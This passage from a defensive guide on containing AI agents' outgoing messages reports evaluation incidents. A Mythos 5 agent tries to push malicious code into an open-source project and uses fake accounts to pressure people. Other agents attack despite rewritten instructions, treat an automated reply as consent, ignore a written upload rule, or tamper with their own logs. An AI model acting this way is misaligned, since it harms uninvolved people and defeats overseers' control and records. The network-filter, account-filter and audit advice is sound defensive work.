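In that long effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent had mistakenly connected the project with its task. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned publicly that the code was malicious, and two accounts that the agent controlled argued with him.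 Demir didn't realise they were run by an AI, and he told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then checked the code again and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents' actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI says monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

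The tests had no network restriction, so they can't show whether one would have held. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although some agents with correct instructions acted the same way.

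ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from a professional body for accountants, reports two reasons why everyday users shouldn't expect the same results: publicly sold models have misuse filters, and properly configured agents have restricted internet access. The filters are a good reason to expect fewer cyberattacks, but they weren't designed to catch a false promise to a customer or an unwanted email. The second reason applies only to organisations that have restricted access. The shop's agent also has a much easier job, so the rate of 10 runs in 122 isn't an estimate for it. It could still use the same kinds of route if they were open.

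AISI followed up with experiments in a simulated copy of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. When they edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI cautions that it studied only cyber evaluations and that models may act differently when they detect a simulation.

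The behaviour varies widely between models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a simulated attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

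Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. An outbox should therefore reply to a submitted draft with only "received", and no automatic reply in the system should contain wording that an agent could treat as consent.

There is little evidence from ordinary work, but Tech Trenches gives one example. Its author's coding agent had permission to upload code to a shared server. After the first unwanted upload, he added a written rule, in capitals, never to upload without his instruction, but the agent did it again. He concluded that the permission was enforced and the rule was not.

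### Network filters and account filters

AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from 1 October, says it has tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and can now resume most of the work. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that future evaluations will run without internet access, but AISI's August report describes a looser rule, under which staff must justify internet access each time.

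That rule is a form of default-deny networking, which blocks every connection the operator hasn't listed. The alternative, a list of forbidden sites, fails as soon as the agent finds a messaging site that isn't on it.

NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes which sites an agent can reach in NemoClaw, a package that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted workspace. The basic list of allowed sites leaves out GitHub and all messaging services. The default setting adds some sites for software development and, if the operator has selected it, web search. The operator can make most of the additions read-only. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted site, the system blocks the connection, logs it and asks the operator whether to allow it. If the operator approves, the site stays open for the rest of the session. One approval can therefore permit many messages, and the approval screen shows the destination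 and the program but not the text the agent wants to send.

A rule can also depend on which program is making the connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a connection is allowed only if its destination and program both match the same entry. An installer can then reach the software library while the agent's other programs can't. For some destinations, the system also checks which page each request concerns and whether it reads or submits data. It lets traffic to others through uninspected, so staff should find out which entries work that way.

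A network filter can't tell apart people who use the same service. If the shop permits a chat service so that the agent can write to the shop's courier, the agent can also write to anyone else on that service. So the shop also needs an account filter, which controls whom the agent may contact there and should work like the outbox's recipient check.

Pirch and colleagues recommend filtering at both the network and account levels. In their tests, NemoClaw's network filter stopped its agent from fetching an arbitrary web page, which the other three agents did. But NemoClaw's agent still sent the unauthorised message, because the message went through a chat service the agent had permission to use. An account filter alone would not block messages from a new webmail account, because it covers only the services it is connected to.

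| What the agent does | Network filter | Account filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to register for webmail at an unlisted site | Blocks it | No effect |
| Messages a stranger on a permitted chat service | No effect | Blocks it |
| Sends a false statement to a permitted customer | No effect | No effect |
| Makes a refund that causes the payment company to send an email | No effect | No effect |
| Asks a colleague to pass a message on | No effect | No effect |

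Even when both filters work perfectly, they don't cover the last three rows. Review at the outbox can catch the false statement, and a limit on refunds also limits the emails they trigger. Read-only access leaves a smaller gap, because every request shows the receiving site which page the agent wants, and an agent could put information in that request. The shop can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the manuals and policies the agent needs. The filters may also have flaws, as OpenAI's restriction did, so the shop needs a way to find messages that have already got out.

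### Auditing outgoing activity

An audit compares the outbox's log with records that neither the agent nor the outbox can change. The shop could use:

- the mail company's list of messages it accepted
- the network gateway's record of permitted and refused connections
- the activity logs of its chat, calendar, document and code services
- the payment and courier companies' records of notices they sent to customers

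The comparison has to match individual messages, because the totals can agree even when the messages differ. Suppose the outbox's log and the mail company's list each show 200 emails for one day, but only 198 match. Two emails in the log never reached the mail company, and these may be failed deliveries. The mail company also accepted two emails that aren't in the log, which suggests that another program can use the shop's mail account.

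A refund notice won't appear in the outbox's log, so staff check that it matches an authorised refund. They also look for chat messages, posts, invitations and document comments that have no approved draft. When the gateway can't read the traffic, it can still record how much data went where. An agent that only looks up manuals should receive far more data than it sends, so a large upload is suspicious. Unusual outgoing data triggered AISI's alert.

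The agent's own log isn't an independent record. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, someone who could chat with the agent got it to tamper with its log files in three of the four systems. The gateway should write its log to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. The researchers monitored the agents from the operating system, outside the agents' control, and had to extend the monitor to every program an agent started because a monitor attached to only one program can miss what the others do. Similarly, an audit that follows only the main agent can miss what its sub-agents do.

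Staff should also measure how much of the agents' activity the records cover. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If the shop's audit covered 75% of traffic and a stray message were equally likely to be anywhere, there would be a 25% chance that the message fell outside the audit. The risk may be higher, because messages that bypass the outbox probably come more often from places staff forgot to monitor.

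The interval between audits adds to the time to detect an open route. At 20 messages a minute, the route could carry 28,800 messages before a daily audit found it, and 1,200 before an hourly one. Software can do the matching every hour and leave only the exceptions for staff. Repeated refused connections should alert the person on duty immediately, without waiting for the audit, since they may be the only warning before an agent finds a way through.

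Staff can test the audit by sending one harmless, numbered message by each route in the inventory, from the agent's machine to accounts the shop owns. If a filter is supposed to block the message, they check that it didn't arrive and that the gateway logged the attempt. If the message arrives, they check that the audit reports it. They should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool.

When the audit finds a message that nobody can explain, the person on duty should stop the agent and close the route before looking for the cause. If the agent may have opened its own account with an outside service, the shop also has to ask that service to suspend the account, because revoking the shop's credentials won't affect it.

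The audit can't find a message a colleague passed on by phone, or one from a machine nobody at the shop knew about. The shop will probably learn of these only from the people who received them. Such messages won't carry the contact line the outbox adds, so the shop should also publish a phone number answered by a person on its website.
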